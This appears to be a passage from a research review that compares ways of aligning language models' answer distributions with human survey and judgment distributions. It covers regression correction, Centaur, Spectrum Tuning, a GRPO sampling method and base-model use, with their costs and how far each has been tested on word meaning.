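The main remedy in Kambhatla and colleagues' study uses a regression to correct the model's answers without changing the model. Suppose a model divides its answers to a question 60–20–20–0 among four options, and people divide theirs 25–50–10–15. This gives four training pairs, which are 60 with 25, 20 with 50, 20 with 10, and 0 with 15. The regression learns to predict the human share from the model's share, and its predictions for a new question are then rescaled to add up to 100%.

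The researchers tested this on 92 questions: 14 on science and health from the Wellcome Global Monitor, 38 from the Pew surveys of Americans, and 40 from the World Values Survey. They used 15 models and kept the test questions separate from those used to fit the regression. Correction improved the match in 94.8% of settings, and the average gain was 16.3 points. The next table gives the average scores of five of the models when the prompt had no demographic information.

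| How the researchers collected the answers | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Same question, sampled five times | 64.0 | 84.6 |
| Five rewordings of the question | 64.1 | 84.6 |
| Percentages written by the model | 80.1 | 85.1 |

Asking for percentages therefore achieved most of the improvement without any human data.

Some of the gain probably doesn't come from information in the models' answers. On the World Values Survey, the corrected score was exactly 80.3 in nine of the 15 combinations of these models and methods. The scores would be unlikely to match so often if the corrected answers still depended on the model, so the best-fitting regression probably predicted the same share for every option, which becomes an even split after rescaling. If so, an even split scores 80.3 on these questions, more than the 75.2 that Claude's percentages scored before correction.

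When models wrote percentages, correction brought their answers closer to those of 73.6% of demographic groups in the Wellcome survey, 68.4% in the Pew surveys and 78.2% in the World Values Survey. Few of these changes are statistically significant for a single group, because each depends on only four to six test examples. Agreement improved most for groups that the models had matched badly, and it fell for some that they had matched well.

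| Region, average of five models | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Central Africa | 69.7 | 81.1 |
| Southern Africa | 74.4 | 85.9 |
| Northern Europe | 86.2 | 84.1 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 85.6 | 82.6 |

The losses can be much larger for an individual model. Llama 3.2 90B fell from 94.7 to 83.5 for Australia and New Zealand. A single regression for all groups corrects the average error across groups, so it introduces an error where a model was already nearly right. Kambhatla and colleagues expect a separate regression for each group to work better, but this would require survey data from every group.

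One to ten human distributions were usually enough to fit the regression. With five, the worst-affected group scored 2.4 points lower than with the full training data. A researcher could therefore survey people about five or ten words and use the results to correct a model's answers about other words. Like changing the temperature, this should help a model that is too certain but not one that ranks the words differently from people, because the correction uses only the model's probability and not the word.

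### Training on human answers

Further training can change the judgments themselves. Researchers produced *Centaur* by fine-tuning a model on the responses in Psych-101, the smaller dataset that Psych-201 extends. Binz and colleagues tested it on tasks outside its training data, where its predictions of people's responses improved by an average d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10). The 95% interval is wide, at about 0.08 to 0.48, but the estimate is more than twice the average loss from instruction tuning.

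So post-training doesn't have to reduce agreement with people. Centaur learned to predict what people did, including their mistakes, while a chat model learns to produce replies that people approve of. However, the new tasks came in the same transcript format as the training data, and Binz and colleagues don't report whether Centaur can still hold a conversation.

*Spectrum Tuning*, by Sorensen and colleagues, applies the same idea to a wider range of material. The training data come from more than 40 sources, including surveys, individual preferences and random draws. Each training text usually starts with a description of the task, followed by a series of answers in random order, often from one person. Only the answers count towards the loss. The model has only the description when it predicts the first answer, so it does best by matching its probabilities to how often each answer occurs.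 For later answers, it can also improve its predictions by learning from the earlier ones.

The researchers applied Spectrum Tuning to three base models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and compared the tuned models with the original base and chat versions on seven new datasets. They used Jensen-Shannon divergence, the square of the distance defined in the first section. The average was 0.228 for the chat models, 0.083 for the base models and 0.069 for the tuned models. In 21 individual comparisons with the base models, the tuned models did better in 10, equally well in 10 and worse in one.

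Spectrum tuning produced the same average, 0.069, when it started from the chat models instead of the base models. The spread that post-training removes can therefore be recovered, but the result is no longer an ordinary chat model. Spectrum-tuned models generally do worse than chat models on standard benchmarks, scoring about the same as their base models, and they often ignore precise instructions such as "In five words".

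A newer method keeps more of the chat model's abilities. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, start with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model that can describe a distribution correctly but doesn't sample from it. Asked to toss a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, it gave heads a probability of 68%. They trained it with GRPO, which generates a group of replies to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A single score for how well the whole group matches the target would be useless, since no reply would be above average. They therefore score each reply separately:

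score = 2 × (target share of this answer − share of the other replies that give it).

If the target is 70% "yes" and 98% of the other replies are "yes", another "yes" scores −0.56 and a "no" scores 0.56. Once 70% of replies are "yes", both answers score zero on average, so training no longer favors either one.

The researchers measured error as the total variation distance from the target, beyond what a perfect sampler would show with the same number of draws. The method removed 80% to 92% of this error on new prompts from the two training tasks, which were about national opinion surveys and coloured balls in an urn. It removed 61% to 72% on book preferences, which were not in the training data. The model's MMLU score fell by 2.1 points, and its instruction-following score did not change significantly.

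In a separate experiment with mathematical distributions, ordinary supervised training on target distributions lowered the MMLU score by 10 points and the instruction-following score by 23, while Arabi and colleagues' method left both almost unchanged. Prompting and temperature had limited effects on a model this small in the same experiment. On unfamiliar types of distribution, verbalized sampling removed 12% of the error, and a temperature chosen separately for each target, with the target already known, removed 19%. Arabi and colleagues' method removed 36%.

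Most of the prompts stated the target distribution, which makes the results less relevant to ordinary meaning, since someone who already knows what share of people say yes doesn't need to ask a model. In a harder version, the researchers left out the percentages, so the model had to infer them from information such as the respondent's country. Training still removed 56% to 69% of the error. To apply the method to words, researchers would train the model to match survey shares for some words and test it on others.

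### Going back to the base model

If the base model is available, a researcher can use its probabilities directly instead of trying to repair the chat model. This works best when the possible answers are fixed, the prompt includes a few examples, and the share of people who give each answer matters more than a helpful reply. In Sorensen and colleagues' seven datasets, the base model was closer to the target than its chat version in 20 of 21 comparisons, with Llama on the urn task the only exception.

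Those comparisons rescaled the probabilities of the valid answers to add up to 1, which hides how much probability the base models put on invalid answers. Without examples, the base models put only about half their probability on valid answers. On open-ended tasks with answers that a program could check, fewer than 20% of their replies were valid, compared with over 70% for the chat models. Base models also don't reliably follow instructions about context, such as to consider only how a term is used in a park regulation. Companies also often don't release the base versions of their best models.

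*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) partly restores the base model by replacing some of a post-trained model's layers with the base model's. In three model families, this method gave the most varied answers of those compared on questions with many correct answers, and its accuracy was high. It also worked with verbalized sampling. But it requires the weights of both models, and variety among correct answers doesn't show whether the model divides its probability as people do.

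### Which remedies have researchers tested on word meaning?

Most of the evidence comes from opinions, preferences and behaviour, as the last column of the table shows.

| Remedy | What it needs | Cost in usefulness | Closest test to word meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompting | a description of a person or group | little | Psych-201 as a whole, which includes some word tasks |
| Verbalized sampling | only a new prompt | some loss of quality in writing | lists of valid answers, such as US states |
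| Regression | a few human distributions | none, since the model doesn't change | opinion surveys |
| Centaur | a large collection of human responses | not reported by Binz and colleagues | new tasks in Psych-201 |
| Spectrum Tuning | varied human data and access to the weights | weaker on benchmarks and precise instructions | judgments about which numbers fit a pattern |
| Arabi and colleagues' method | target distributions and access to the weights | 2.1 points on MMLU | opinion surveys and book preferences |
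| Base model | the base weights and usually some examples | unreliable instruction following | insurance disputes and word similarity |

Of the tasks used to test Spectrum Tuning, the number task is the most similar to asking whether a canoe is a vehicle, because both ask people to judge whether something belongs in a category. On this task, the tuned models had a divergence of 0.051 to 0.055, compared with 0.094 to 0.138 for the chat models. The base models did about as well without the extra training, with a divergence of 0.043 to 0.060.

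Two simpler remedies described earlier have some direct support. A few worked examples helped InstructGPT on the insurance disputes, and fine-tuning helped in Sileo and Moens's study of probability words. But both studies used models from 2023 or earlier, and neither shows whether training a chat model on some words would make it agree more with people about others.

Replacing a chat model with its base model often reduced agreement with people on language judgments. Researchers have compared this remedy with chat models more directly than any other. In the clearest case, Llama 70B on the insurance disputes, the base model agreed less with ordinary readers than the chat model did when the prompt contained no examples.
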